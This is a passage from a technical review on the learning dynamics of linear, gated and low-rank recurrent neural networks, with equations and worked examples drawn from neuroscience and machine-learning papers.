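C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

If a category's coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category, however long it trains. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, the network can then learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, which has a coherence of 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 features, which has a coherence of 0.71.

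The model accounts less well for naming. People usually learn and produce names at a middle level ("bird") more readily than broader or narrower ones ("animal", "robin"). On standard tree-structured data, the model always gives the advantage to the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues moved the advantage to the middle level by making the categories at that level very different from one another. The model can therefore produce the effect, but it explains people's behaviour only if real categories have that structure.

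### How a linear RNN learns to remember

In a recurrent network, training also has to create a memory that lasts long enough for the task. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how gradient descent does this when the target is a leaky running total of white noise. After a brief pulse of input, the correct output decays as e^(−c\*t), where c\* is the target rate of forgetting. Time is measured in units of a neuron's own decay time, so c\* = 0.2 means that the memory has to last five times as long as in an unconnected neuron.

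From small random weights, learning has two phases. The input weights and output weights first grow towards a common direction, and the recurrent matrix grows along that direction too. One of its eigenvalues then separates from the cluster around zero where the others remain. After that the response to a pulse is approximately z²e^(−ct), where z is the common size of the input and output weights and 1 − c is the outlying eigenvalue. If T is training time, the whole network follows two equations:

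dc/dT = z⁴/(2c²) − 2z²/(c + c\*)²

dz/dT = −z³/c + 2z/(c + c\*)

Both rates are zero at c = c\* and z = 1, where the response is exactly right. With c\* = 0.2, the outlying eigenvalue has to reach 0.8. In simulations with 250 neurons, the eigenvalue closely followed the predicted path.

The equations also show why the improvement comes suddenly. If z is held at 1 and c\* approaches zero, so that the task requires a perfect memory, the first equation becomes dc/dT = −3/(2c²), whose solution is c³ = c₀³ − 9T/2. From c₀ = 1, the network reaches a perfect memory at T = 2/9. Its memory lasts only 1.26 units halfway through that time, and only 2.15 units after 90 per cent of it. Nearly all of the gain comes at the end, and the change is sharper than in the S-shaped curves of feedforward networks.

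Bordelon and colleagues assumed that the neurons themselves are noiseless. Without noise, many networks solve the task equally well, because we can rotate the activity, or double the input weights and halve the output weights, without changing the output. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, added noise to the neurons and found that it removes much of this freedom. While the weights are small, their components along a direction with noise level n grow at the rate

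λ = −(κ + n/4γ) + √(n²/16γ² + 1/(c\* + γ)²)

where γ is the neurons' leak and κ is the strength of a penalty on large input and output weights. With γ = c\* = 1 and no penalty, the rate is 0.31 for n = 1 and 0.12 for n = 4. After 20 units of training time, the quieter direction has grown about 46 times as much as the noisier one. The network therefore places its memory in the quietest direction, whereas in the noiseless theory the random starting weights determine the direction.

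Noise also upsets the balance between input and output weights. Smaller output weights reduce the noise in the output, and larger input weights can compensate for the weaker signal. With no penalty, training drives the output weights towards zero and the input weights towards infinity. A penalty prevents this, but then strong noise can stop learning altogether. In the same example with κ = 0.1, the growth rate becomes negative once n exceeds 4.8, so small weights shrink to zero and the network never learns the task. Adding noise to make a network more like a brain may therefore change which solution it finds.

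### Linear in the inputs or linear in the weights

All of these networks are linear in their inputs but nonlinear in their weights, because the weights multiply one another. The opposite combination is also tractable. Suppose a network's weights θ stay very close to their starting values θ₀ during training. Then its output is approximately

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. This is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated nonlinear function of the input x. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training that changes the internal features the rich or feature-learning regime.

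A very wide network can be lazy because it spreads the work so thinly. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = (x/√p)(w₁w₁′ + w₂w₂′ + … + wₚwₚ′)

where p is the number of hidden units and every weight starts at 1 or −1. Suppose training has to raise the slope of this function by 1. With p = 10,000, the sum in brackets has to rise by 100, so each product changes by about 0.01 and each weight by about 0.005. The output changes substantially while every weight stays almost where it was.

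Such a network can't learn features, because its features are the slopes ∇f(x; θ₀), which are fixed before training begins. Training only sets the weight on each slope, so the similarity between two inputs, as far as learning is concerned, never changes. In the four-item example, by contrast, the hidden layer changes a great deal. Once the network has learned the first two modes, the canary and the salmon have identical hidden activity, and the dot product between them is 1.09, the same as that of the canary with itself. When the network learns the third mode, the dot product between the two falls to 0.59 and the canary's with itself rises to 1.59. A lazy network could learn the right outputs, but it would never go through a stage at which it represents all animals identically.

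Starting weights, as well as width, can make a network lazy. Suppose one weight in the two-weight chain starts at 10, the other starts at 0, and the target product is 1. Training conserves the difference of their squares, so the weights end at about 10.0005 and 0.1, and only the small one has moved noticeably. Bordelon and colleagues analysed recurrent networks with starting weights large enough that the eigenvalue the task requires already lies within the spread of the starting eigenvalues. Such a network can also be lazy, fitting the target while its recurrent dynamics stay nearly fixed.

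The transitive inference models with a fixed random hidden layer were also linear in their trained weights, and they generalised better than networks that learned their own features. So feature learning does not always help. But a modeller can't use the lazy limit to explain how internal categories develop, because internal representations are treated as fixed in that limit.

### Exclusive-or and gates

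A network that is linear in its inputs fails on some very simple tasks. One is exclusive-or, where the target is 1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. If each input is coded as 1 or −1, the target times either input averages to zero over the four possible pairs, so every singular value of the task is zero. A deep linear network therefore learns nothing from the task, however many layers it has, and its best output is zero for every pair.

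Adding gates to a linear network lets it solve this task. When the first input is 1, the correct answer is minus the second input, and when the first input is −1, the answer is the second input. Both are linear functions, so two linear pathways are enough if a gate turns on the right one for each example.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) turned this idea into a general class of models, the gated deep linear network. Its layers can be connected in any arrangement that has no loops. Each layer adds up the signals from the connections that are switched on, and a gate on the layer can silence the result. Apart from this gating, the network is linear. The modeller specifies the gates in advance as part of the data, and they may differ from example to example.

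Because the gates are fixed, their only effect on learning is to change which examples each pathway receives. Take parallel pathways with two layers each and balanced weights, and assume that the same input patterns serve for all of them. The strength of a mode in pathway i then follows

τ daᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(sᵢ − Σⱼ dᵢⱼaⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of the link between input and target, averaged over all examples, with those where pathway i is off counted as zero. Similarly, dᵢⱼ measures the strength of the input on examples where pathways i and j are both on. This reduction is exact if the weights start aligned with the modes, and a good approximation if they start small and random.

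For exclusive-or, Saxe and colleagues used four pathways, each active for only one example, so no two are active together. Each pathway has s = √2/4 and d = ½, so its strength settles at s/d = 0.71. Since each input pair has length √2, the pathway's output has size 1 and the correct sign. The predicted learning curve nearly matched those from ten simulations of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units.

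### The race between pathways

When two pathways could both learn the same thing, they compete. Suppose a target is the same simple function of the input on every trial, with s = 1. Pathway 1 is always on and pathway 2 is on for half of the trials. Their equations are

τ da₁/dt = 2a₁(1 − a₁ − ½a₂)

τ da₂/dt = 2a₂(½ − ½a₁ − ½a₂)

Both pathways start at a strength of 0.001. Early in training, pathway 1 grows at twice the exponential rate of pathway 2. By the time pathway 1 has almost reached its final strength of 1, pathway 2 has only reached about 0.03. There is then no error left for pathway 2 to learn from, so it never becomes important. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race. The race favours pathways that many examples share, because they receive more training.

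A layer also learns faster if many pathways run through it. Saxe and colleagues built a network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, connected through a shared middle section. The gates selected one input group and one output group on each trial, and the network trained on 28 of the 49 possible pathways. Each input matrix was on four of the trained pathways, while the shared middle matrix was on all 28. The middle matrix's singular values changed √7 (about 2.6) times as much as those of the outer matrices.

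After training, the network represented each item the same way whichever input group it came through, and it gave correct outputs on the 21 routes it never trained on. This is a clear account of how shared structure can produce generalisation. But the gates already determined which inputs the network ignored and which outputs it used, so much of the routing problem was solved before training started.

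### When a ReLU network sets its own gates

A ReLU unit acts as a linear unit that is switched on only when its total input is positive. The same weights determine both when the unit is on and what it outputs, so the gates in a ReLU network are less flexible than those in a gated linear network, where the modeller can choose any pattern.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, looked for gated linear networks that match a ReLU network, meaning that the two give the same output for every training example at every moment of training. Such a match always exists, because we could record when each ReLU unit is on and copy the pattern. But a copy with as many gating patterns as units explains nothing. The useful matches have a few pathways that each stand for many units.

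Their first example adds a third input to exclusive-or, equal to Δ when the answer is 1 and −Δ when it is −1. For any Δ above zero, a linear boundary can separate the answers. One candidate network has two pathways, one for each answer. The first two inputs cancel when we add up the examples for a given answer, so each pathway has a singular value of Δ/2. The other candidate has four pathways, one for each example, with singular values of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two values are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², so the winner of the race should change at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82.

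Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units behaved like whichever candidate learned faster. They therefore adopted a nonlinear solution between 0 and about 0.82, even though a linear one would have worked. Learning speed predicted the outcome better here than the common intuition that networks prefer the simplest solution.

The second example is closer to a cognitive task. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must output both the properties the item always has and those it has only in that context. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts, so no unit was specific to a single context. With four and five contexts, each contextual pathway was likewise off in only one. In the race between pathways, those active in two contexts learned faster than those active in one. This may explain why neuroscientists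 often find neurons that respond to mixtures of task variables (mixed selectivity).

Jarvis and colleagues also argue that this match is unique apart from trivial rearrangements such as reordering the units. They prove that most alternative gating patterns are either impossible for a ReLU network with one hidden layer or slower to learn. That leaves two candidates, which they compare in simulations. The claim is convincing for this dataset, but it is not a general theorem about ReLU networks.

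Exact solutions also require that the pathways' input and target statistics share the same modes, and that the weights align with those modes early in training. In these one-hidden-layer examples, the gates also stayed constant from the start. The alignment became less reliable with a second hidden layer. Over 100 runs, the timing of the drop in loss varied for both the ReLU networks and the gated networks, although typical runs still agreed closely. The first hidden layer did no gating, and the second used much the same pattern of shared contextual pathways as before.

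Finding the gates is also a practical problem for the modeller. Jarvis and colleagues recovered the right pathways in the three-context task by applying a simple clustering method to a trained ReLU network. The gated model then explains why those pathways came to dominate, but identifying them required the trained network. They acknowledge that the approach stops being informative when a network needs many pathways.

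### Gates that learn which task is current

Training can also set the gates directly. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network whose output is

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

The W's are weight matrices for two parallel pathways, and the gates c₁ and c₂ are single numbers. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the gates, but the gates change faster, and penalties keep them from becoming negative or growing without limit. The network trains on two tasks in alternating blocks, and it receives no label for the current task and no cue when the task changes.

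In the early blocks, both weight matrices moved towards the current task and overwrote the previous one, so the network relearned each task from scratch. After several switches, each matrix settled on a different task. The network then adapted to a switch mainly by changing its gates, and it did so more and more quickly. Sandbrink and colleagues call these the forgetful and flexible regimes. An otherwise identical network with slow, unpenalised gates stayed in the forgetful regime.

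The reduced equations show how specialisation sustains itself. Ignoring the penalties, and writing w₁ and w₂ for the two pathways' reduced weights, they are

τ_w dwᵢ/dt = cᵢ × error

τ_c dcᵢ/dt = wᵢ · error

Tasks 1 and 2 require the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. Suppose the pathways have specialised, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the network is doing task 1 with gates of 1 and 0. When the task switches, the error becomes (−1, 1). The first gate's rate of change is then proportional to −1 and the second's to 1, so the first gate starts to close and the second starts to open. In the main simulation the gates' time constant was 0.03 and the weights' was 1.3. The gates can therefore finish switching before the weights have moved far, which protects what the weights have learned.

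Now suppose both pathways have learned task 1, so that w₁ = w₂ = (1, 0), with both gates at 0.5. Switching to task 2 gives the same error, but it lowers both gates equally. No setting of the gates can produce (0, 1), so the weights have to change and the network forgets task 1.

Longer blocks led to faster switching later, whereas neural networks usually learn best from shuffled examples. Sandbrink and colleagues compared this with human data, in which people also switch tasks faster after more practice. Flexible networks that had learned three tasks with three pathways also quickly learned new tasks made by adding two of the old ones.

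This partly answers the question of who sets the gates, since the modeller supplies only their speed and limits. But each gate turns a whole linear task on or off for a period of time. Solving exclusive-or on shuffled examples requires a gate that depends on the current input, whereas these gates can change only after an error. The theory also assumes that different tasks' responses to the same input are at right angles to each other, although Sandbrink and colleagues simulated other cases. They also put such a gated layer into a nonlinear image classifier that switched between two digit tasks, which they described as a limited proof of concept.

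### Whether to study linear models first

Nam and colleagues argue that researchers trying to explain a training phenomenon should first check whether a layered linear model reproduces it. If it does, the cause is probably the way layers multiply each other's learning rates, and the explanation doesn't need nonlinear units or special features of the dataset.

One of Nam and colleagues' examples is emergence, the sudden appearance of a skill as a model receives more training, data or parameters. Their task mixes many parity problems, some much more common than others. In each, the network must tell whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Their model gives each problem a product of two weights, so each skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. A skill that appears half as often takes twice as long to learn. When fitted to the first skill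 alone, the model closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others.

Another example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Nam and colleagues treat it as a slow move from the lazy regime to the feature-learning one. If they are right, making the starting weights or outputs smaller relative to the targets should remove the delay. They cite experiments in which scaling down the output removed it in a small image classifier and in a one-layer transformer doing modular arithmetic. This is fairly strong support, because the prediction came from a model without nonlinear units but held in networks that have them.

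The emergence example also shows the limits of the approach. Nam and colleagues' definition allows the model to be nonlinear in its inputs, so they could supply each parity function as a ready-made feature. The model therefore explains when a network acquires each skill but not how it discovers parity. A purely linear network learns nothing from exclusive-or, the simplest parity problem. Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations, and that practical networks lose performance without them. They recommend adding the nonlinearity back once the simpler model has failed, possibly as a small correction to a known solution.

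## Recurrent networks with low-rank connections

The recurrent networks in the last section were linear, so they could keep a running total but could not settle into one of two stable states. Low-rank networks use nonlinear units and restrict the connections between them. In the simplest case, each unit i has two numbers, mᵢ and nᵢ, and the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. The recurrent weights of 1,000 units depend on 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The weight matrix has rank one, and a sum of R such matrices has rank R.

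In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) pointed out that several older designs already had low-rank connections. Hopfield's memory network, for instance, adds one rank-one term for every pattern it stores. According to a review, *The geometry of cognition* (2026), researchers have since used low-rank networks to explain how a circuit selects information by context, produces flexible timing and supports several outputs at once.

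### Reducing the network to one variable

If we measure time in units of each neuron's own decay time, a rank-one network follows

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + Iu, where J = mnᵀ/N

Here x lists the total input to each unit, and φ (tanh in this example) turns that input into a firing rate. The vector I sets how strongly an external signal u drives each unit.

Multiplying out the recurrent term gives

Jφ(x) = m × [n·φ(x)/N]

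The bracket is a single number, so the recurrent input is always a multiple of m. The vector n determines how much each unit's rate contributes to that number.

Now suppose m and I are at right angles, and write the activity as x = κm + vI + r, where r is whatever lies outside those two directions. Substituting this into the rate equation and collecting the terms along each direction gives

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(κmᵢ + vIᵢ + rᵢ)

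dv/dt = −v + u

dr/dt = −r

The remainder r receives no input, so it decays to less than one per cent of its initial size after five time units, and we can then drop it from the first equation. The activity ends up in the plane that contains m and I, and the recurrent connections contribute only along m. This derivation is exact for any number of units and any weights.

If every mᵢ is 1, every nᵢ is 2 and there is no input, the first equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ, which has fixed points at 0 and about ±1.9. This is the one-bit, one-unit memory from the start of the report, with its activity measured on a different scale.

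In recordings, neurons often respond to the same event in quite different ways. The low-rank model can reproduce this because each unit has its own values of mᵢ and Iᵢ. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that some units became more active after an input and others less active. The two main directions of the population's activity still lay in the plane spanned by m and I, although the network also had random connections that the derivation above leaves out.

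### The overlap equation

The equation for κ still contains a sum over every unit. We can simplify it if each unit's mᵢ, nᵢ and Iᵢ come from a joint Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. With many units, the sum approaches an average, and for Gaussian variables the average of n tanh(z) equals the covariance of n and z times the average slope of tanh at z. Setting z = κm + vI gives

dκ/dt = −κ + G(σₙₘκ + σₙᵢv)

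The overlap σₙₘ is the average of nᵢmᵢ over the units, and σₙᵢ is the average of nᵢIᵢ. The gain G is the average slope of tanh across the population. If m and I have a variance of 1, the inputs to the units have a variance of κ² + v², and G depends only on this variance. G is 1 when the network is at rest and 0.61 when the inputs have a standard deviation of 1. It falls to about 0.25 when the standard deviation is 3, because most units are then close to their maximum or minimum rate.

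In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) generalised this equation to any rank and to several populations of units. Their equation implies that two large networks of this kind with completely different weights will behave alike if their overlaps and variances are the same.

### A one-bit memory

With no input, the equation is dκ/dt = κ(Gσₙₘ − 1). The gain G can't exceed 1, so if the overlap σₙₘ between m and n is below 1, activity always decays, as it did in the leaky one-unit memory.

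If the overlap σₙₘ is above 1, small activity grows until the gain drops to 1/σₙₘ. With an overlap of 2, the gain drops to 0.5 at κ = ±1.34. These two states are stable, so the network can store one bit. A small displacement from either state shrinks with a time constant of about 1.4.

An input can write the bit if it overlaps with n. Suppose the network is in the negative state and receives a constant input with σₙᵢ = 1. An input of 0.3 moves κ from −1.34 to about −1.0, and κ returns to −1.34 when the input ends. An input of 0.5 removes the negative state, so κ rises to the positive state and stays there after the input ends.

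Real circuits probably also contain connections unrelated to the task, which Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic represented by adding random weights. Weak random weights reduce κ slightly. At intermediate strengths, individual units fluctuate chaotically, but the network still has two states with opposite signs of κ, so it can still hold the memory. Very strong random weights overwhelm the low-rank structure and make the activity chaotic.

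A network with an overlap of exactly 1 can accumulate small inputs, but it needs the same fine tuning as the line attractors discussed earlier. If a modeller draws m at random for 1,000 units and sets n equal to m, the overlap will typically differ from 1 by about 0.04, so the modeller has to correct the vectors afterwards.

### A network that selects by context

If the overlap between m and n is 1 and the activity is small enough for the gain to be close to 1, then dκ/dt is roughly σₙᵢv, and the network accumulates each input in proportion to its overlap with n. When one input has an overlap of 1 and another has an overlap of 0, only the first affects κ. The second still drives the units along its own direction, so an experimenter would find it in recordings of the network even though it is not accumulated.

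Animals can also change which input they use. In a common experiment, a sound has two features, such as its location and its pitch, and a cue indicates which one matters on that trial. A rank-one network with a single Gaussian population can't do this. The cue can change the gain, but the same gain multiplies the overlaps for location and for pitch. If the cue cuts the gain to 0.25, both features matter a quarter as much, and their relative influence stays the same.

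Two populations solve the problem because each has its own gain. Let each contain half the units, so that

dκ/dt = −κ + ½G₁(population 1's terms) + ½G₂(population 2's terms)

When location counts, the cue sends a strong, constant input to population 2, positive for some units and negative for others, with a standard deviation of about 3. This input has no overlap with n, so it doesn't push κ in either direction, but it lowers the gain of population 2 to about 0.25. When pitch counts, the cue does the same to population 1. The following overlaps then work:

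| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of n with the location input | 2.13 | −0.53 |
| Overlap of n with the pitch input | −0.53 | 2.13 |
| Overlap of n with m | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gain when location counts | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gain when pitch counts | 0.25 | 1 |

When location is the relevant feature, its total weight is ½(2.13 × 1 − 0.53 × 0.25), or about 1, and the weight of pitch is ½(−0.53 × 1 + 2.13 × 0.25), or about 0. The feedback is ½(1.6 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.25), or 1, so the network accumulates location evidence and ignores pitch. When the cue changes, the two features swap roles. If the location evidence in a trial adds up to 0.2 and the pitch evidence to −0.3, κ ends near 0.2 in the location context and near −0.3 in the pitch context, and its sign gives the correct choice in both.

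### What extra rank and extra populations add

Rank sets the number of variables. A rank-two network has two directions, m₁ and m₂, and two strengths, κ₁ and κ₂. One might expect it to store two bits, but with a single population it can't. Suppose n₁ and m₁ have an overlap of 2, n₂ and m₂ have an overlap of 1.5, and all other overlaps are zero. Then

dκ₁/dt = κ₁(2G − 1)

dκ₂/dt = κ₂(1.5G − 1)

Both equations contain the same gain, G. A state in which only κ₂ is nonzero is at rest when G is 2/3, but at that gain any small amount of κ₁ grows at a rate of 2 × 2/3 − 1, or 1/3, so the state is unstable. Only the two states along m₁ are stable. Beiran and colleagues showed that a single population has at most one pair of stable fixed points, however high its rank.

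If each variable has its own half of the units, with an overlap of 4 within that half, the variables each follow dκ/dt = κ(2G − 1) with separate gains. The network then has four stable states, one for each combination of κ₁ = ±1.34 and κ₂ = ±1.34, so it stores two bits with the same rank as before.

*Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations* (Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2019) compares the minimum rank and number of populations needed for four tasks. Judging the direction of moving dots requires rank one and one population. Adding a context cue requires a second population but no extra rank. Holding a magnitude in memory and comparing it with a later one requires rank two and one population, while comparing two remembered objects requires rank two and two populations. Tasks that involve memory therefore tend to need a higher rank, and tasks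 with rules that change what an input means tend to need more populations. The division isn't strict, since Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed their context-dependent network with rank two.

Beiran and colleagues proved that a network of rank R with enough populations can approximate any system of R variables over a limited range. This removes the worry that low rank is too restrictive, but it also weakens the main benefit of low rank, because each population adds its own overlaps and gain. A network that needs dozens of populations is not much easier to understand than one with unrestricted connections.

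### Gates in the auditory cortex

In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) looked for population gates in rats. The rats heard a warble of high or low pitch from both speakers, mixed with a noise from the left or right speaker. In some blocks of trials they had to use the pitch to decide whether to lick for a reward, and in others they had to use the location of the noise.

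The primary auditory cortex represented both features in both contexts. When a feature was relevant, the sound that required a response also produced activity along an extra direction. The prefrontal cortex represented only the relevant feature.

Barbosa and colleagues then trained a rank-one network on a similar task. They fixed the stimulus and output weights at random values and trained the recurrent weights and the weights from the context cue. The trained network also showed the extra direction. To find its populations, they sorted the units into groups and shuffled the connection values within each group. The network still worked after shuffling if they used at least three groups, so its performance depended on the statistics of each group rather than the exact weights.

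Two of the groups acted as gates. In the pitch context, for example, the cue pushed the location group towards the flat part of its response curve, where a stimulus changes its activity very little. The third group showed no such shift.

Experimenters can't measure gain or connections directly from this kind of recording. In the model, however, a unit with low gain also has a high firing rate before the sound starts, so each group should fire less before the sound in the context where it passes its feature on. Barbosa and colleagues used these firing rates to look for the two groups in the auditory cortex and found a similar structure. This supports the gating account because the prediction came from the model, but the evidence is indirect, since context could change a neuron's resting activity for reasons unrelated to gating.

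### A mechanism that rank one rules out

A network can also select information by changing how it reads its inputs. Near a line of fixed points, an input's lasting effect is its projection onto a vector s, called the selection vector. Context can therefore alter this effect by changing the input's representation, the selection vector, or both.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, found that rank-one networks can only change the input's representation. This follows from the equations, in which an input changes each unit's firing rate by the unit's gain times Iᵢ, and the gains depend on context. The recurrent connections then sum the rates, weighted by n, so n is the selection vector and it never changes. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the selection vector was the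 same in both contexts.

They then built a rank-three network by hand, with a decision variable and one intermediate variable for each feature. Each feature drives its intermediate variable, which passes the signal on with a strength of g₁ or g₂. The selection vector becomes

s = n_d + g₁n₁ + g₂n₂

where n_d belongs to the decision variable and n₁ and n₂ to the intermediate ones. The strengths depend on the units' gains, so a context cue can change s itself. If g₁ is 1 when location counts and 0 when pitch counts, the network includes n₁ in its selection vector only in the location context.

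The two mechanisms can produce very similar trial-averaged activity. The irrelevant feature remains visible in the activity under both, as in the hand-built network above, so its presence does not rule out either one. Animals may use both. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes rats that performed equally well with different solutions, and a theory that linked differences in their neural activity to differences in their behaviour. A modeller who chose the lowest rank that solves the task would have excluded one of the two mechanisms before seeing any data.

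### Designing, training and fitting the vectors

The context-dependent network in the table was designed by hand. Hand design is the most transparent method, since every overlap has a known purpose, but it can only produce mechanisms the designer has thought of.

A designer can also specify the behaviour of κ and have a computer find the weights. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, did this by training a feedforward network with one hidden layer, which has the same form as the right-hand side of the κ equation. The feedforward network takes the current values of the variables and outputs their rates of change. Training it avoids running the recurrent network through time, which is slow and prone to vanishing or exploding gradients. They needed 64 units to embed a simple noisy oscillator and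 512 to embed the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables.

A second approach is to train m and n on the task itself. The modeller specifies only the rank, then uses the overlaps to work out how the trained network solves the task. However, training may fail even at a rank that is sufficient in theory. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) tried to train rank-one networks on two memory tasks that such networks might in principle solve. They used rank two after training failed to find accurate solutions.

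Training under a rank limit can also make a task look simpler than it is, so the low rank of such a network is weak evidence about how many variables the task requires. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that networks of 128 units with rank limits from 8 to 32 ended up with a significantly lower effective rank than an unrestricted version. Its proposed explanation is that gradient descent shrinks the weaker directions faster when it trains the two factors of a matrix instead of the matrix itself.

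Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, made trained low-rank networks more flexible by adding a small second network that scales each rank-one term up or down during a trial. In a linear, rank-one network with an overlap of 1, they could calculate the scaling that any target output f(t) requires. If the output has no constant offset, it is approximately

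s(t) = 1 + f′(t)/f(t)

For a steady ramp, f(t) = t, the scaling must be 1.2 at time 5 and 1.05 at time 20. A scaling of 1 would keep the output constant. The trained network's signal closely matched the formula.

They also trained rank-three networks to measure a time interval and reproduce it. Over ten training runs, the version with scaling consistently had smaller errors than an ordinary low-rank network with a similar number of parameters, including on intervals it had not trained on. The drawback is that the second network has its own full-rank connections, which also need to be explained.

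The remaining option is to fit a low-rank network to recorded activity. The fitted network describes a candidate mechanism in the animal. It can identify how the variables affect one another but not the strength of any particular connection because, according to the overlap equation, many choices of n have the same overlaps with m and I and so produce the same activity.

### Noise reveals the other vector

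The random fluctuations in a recording contain some of the missing information about n. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) solves the case of a linear network driven by rapid noise. If a single noise signal reaches all the units through an input vector, the activity stays in the plane containing m and that vector, as it did with a steady input. If the input vector is at right angles to n, the network behaves as if its units were unconnected.

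The outcome is different if every unit receives its own independent noise. Let m and n have a length of 1, let their overlap ρ be their dot product, and let the recurrent matrix be mnᵀ. The covariance of the activity is then

½{identity + [1/(2 − ρ)] × [nmᵀ + mnᵀ + mmᵀ/(1 − ρ)]}

Without connections, the variance would be 0.5 in every direction. The connections change it in only two directions, both in the plane of m and n. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 1.58 in one of these directions and 0.42 in the other. In general, the direction with the larger variance lies mostly along m, and the one with the smaller variance lies mostly along n.

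The vector n appears because each unit's noise affects the unit itself and, through the recurrent connections, the whole network. Unit i's noise enters the recurrent signal with weight nᵢ, so the correlation between that unit's private fluctuations and the shared activity depends on nᵢ.

A rank-R network with independent noise has activity in every direction, but its connections affect the activity in at most 2R of them. Experimenters who count the dimensions of recorded activity would therefore overestimate the rank. A better sign of low-rank connections is variance that is the same in nearly all directions and higher or lower in only a few.

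The formula also shows that as ρ approaches 1, the network holds information for longer but accumulates more noise. At ρ = 0.9, the largest variance is already 5.9.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues avoided these complications by giving their noise the same low-rank structure as the connections, so the activity never leaves the chosen directions. They acknowledge choosing this noise to keep the analysis in closed form rather than to match measurements. The results of Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues are more useful for interpreting recordings, although they apply only to linear networks at steady state.

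### The ghost model of abrupt learning

A low-rank network's single equation can also help explain why training goes wrong. Like the linear networks in the last section, nonlinear recurrent networks often learn memory tasks suddenly after a long plateau. Dinc and colleagues traced one form of this sudden learning to "ghosts", a type of slow point that can remain after two fixed points meet and disappear. A ghost attracts nearby activity from every direction except the one along which the activity slowly escapes.

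Near a ghost, the whole network follows one equation, after rescaling:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, there are two fixed points, and activity that starts at zero settles into one of them. If r is positive, there are no fixed points, and activity that starts at zero follows κ = √r tan(√r t), which grows without bound as t approaches π/(2√r). When r is positive but small, κ stays small for a long time before rising sharply, and the network can use this delay as a timer.

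In the simplest task that Dinc and colleagues studied, the output had to be 0 until time T and then 1 until time 2T, and the only trainable parameter was r. If the output switches as soon as κ shoots up, the error is the time between the switch and T, which is zero at r\* = π²/(4T²). If r falls below r\*/4, the output does not switch before the trial ends. The error is then T for any value of r, so its slope with respect to r is zero and training stops permanently. They call this region the no-learning zone.

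The region is easy to enter by accident. For T = 100, r\* is about 0.00025, but the slope of the error next to it is about 200,000. Each step tends to overshoot the target, so r jumps back and forth around it. A single step from r\* reaches the no-learning zone if the learning rate is at least

3π⁴/(32T⁵)

or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in this example. Doubling the delay makes the limit 32 times smaller. When r is much larger than r\*, on the other hand, the error is almost flat, so a learning rate that is safe near the target makes slow progress at first. This produces the long plateau and the sudden drop.

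Dinc and colleagues then trained a rank-one network of 100 tanh units on the same task. The network developed a ghost just as its error dropped. With a higher learning rate, training got stuck where the gradient was almost zero. At the lower rate, the network did better than the one-parameter model and eventually stopped jumping around the target, because it could also change how sharply the activity sped up after leaving the ghost.

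The two memory tasks that needed rank two gave more varied results. In one, the network received a cue of +1 or −1 and had to output it after a delay. After the error first dropped, the network had two stable states, one for each answer, but it responded too early. After the error dropped again, the network had a ghost for each cue, which delayed the response. In the other task, the network had to indicate whether two cues matched, and it combined ghosts with oscillations.

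Networks of 100 units with no rank limit also developed ghosts on these two tasks, but they used other mechanisms as well. In the cue-reporting task, a ghost delayed the response to one cue, and activity took a longer, curved path for the other. These were single representative networks, so they show that ghosts can arise without a rank limit, but not how often.

Repeated runs on the timing task give better support for the effect of rank on training. Unrestricted networks could be trained at higher learning rates than rank-one networks. When Dinc and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 100 at a very high learning rate, only a few networks learned the task, and all of them had a rank of at least 10, although a rank-one network can perform it. Making the output less confident also let stuck networks resume learning, which is good evidence that a flat error had stopped them.

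## Recurrent networks with only a few units or with piecewise-linear units

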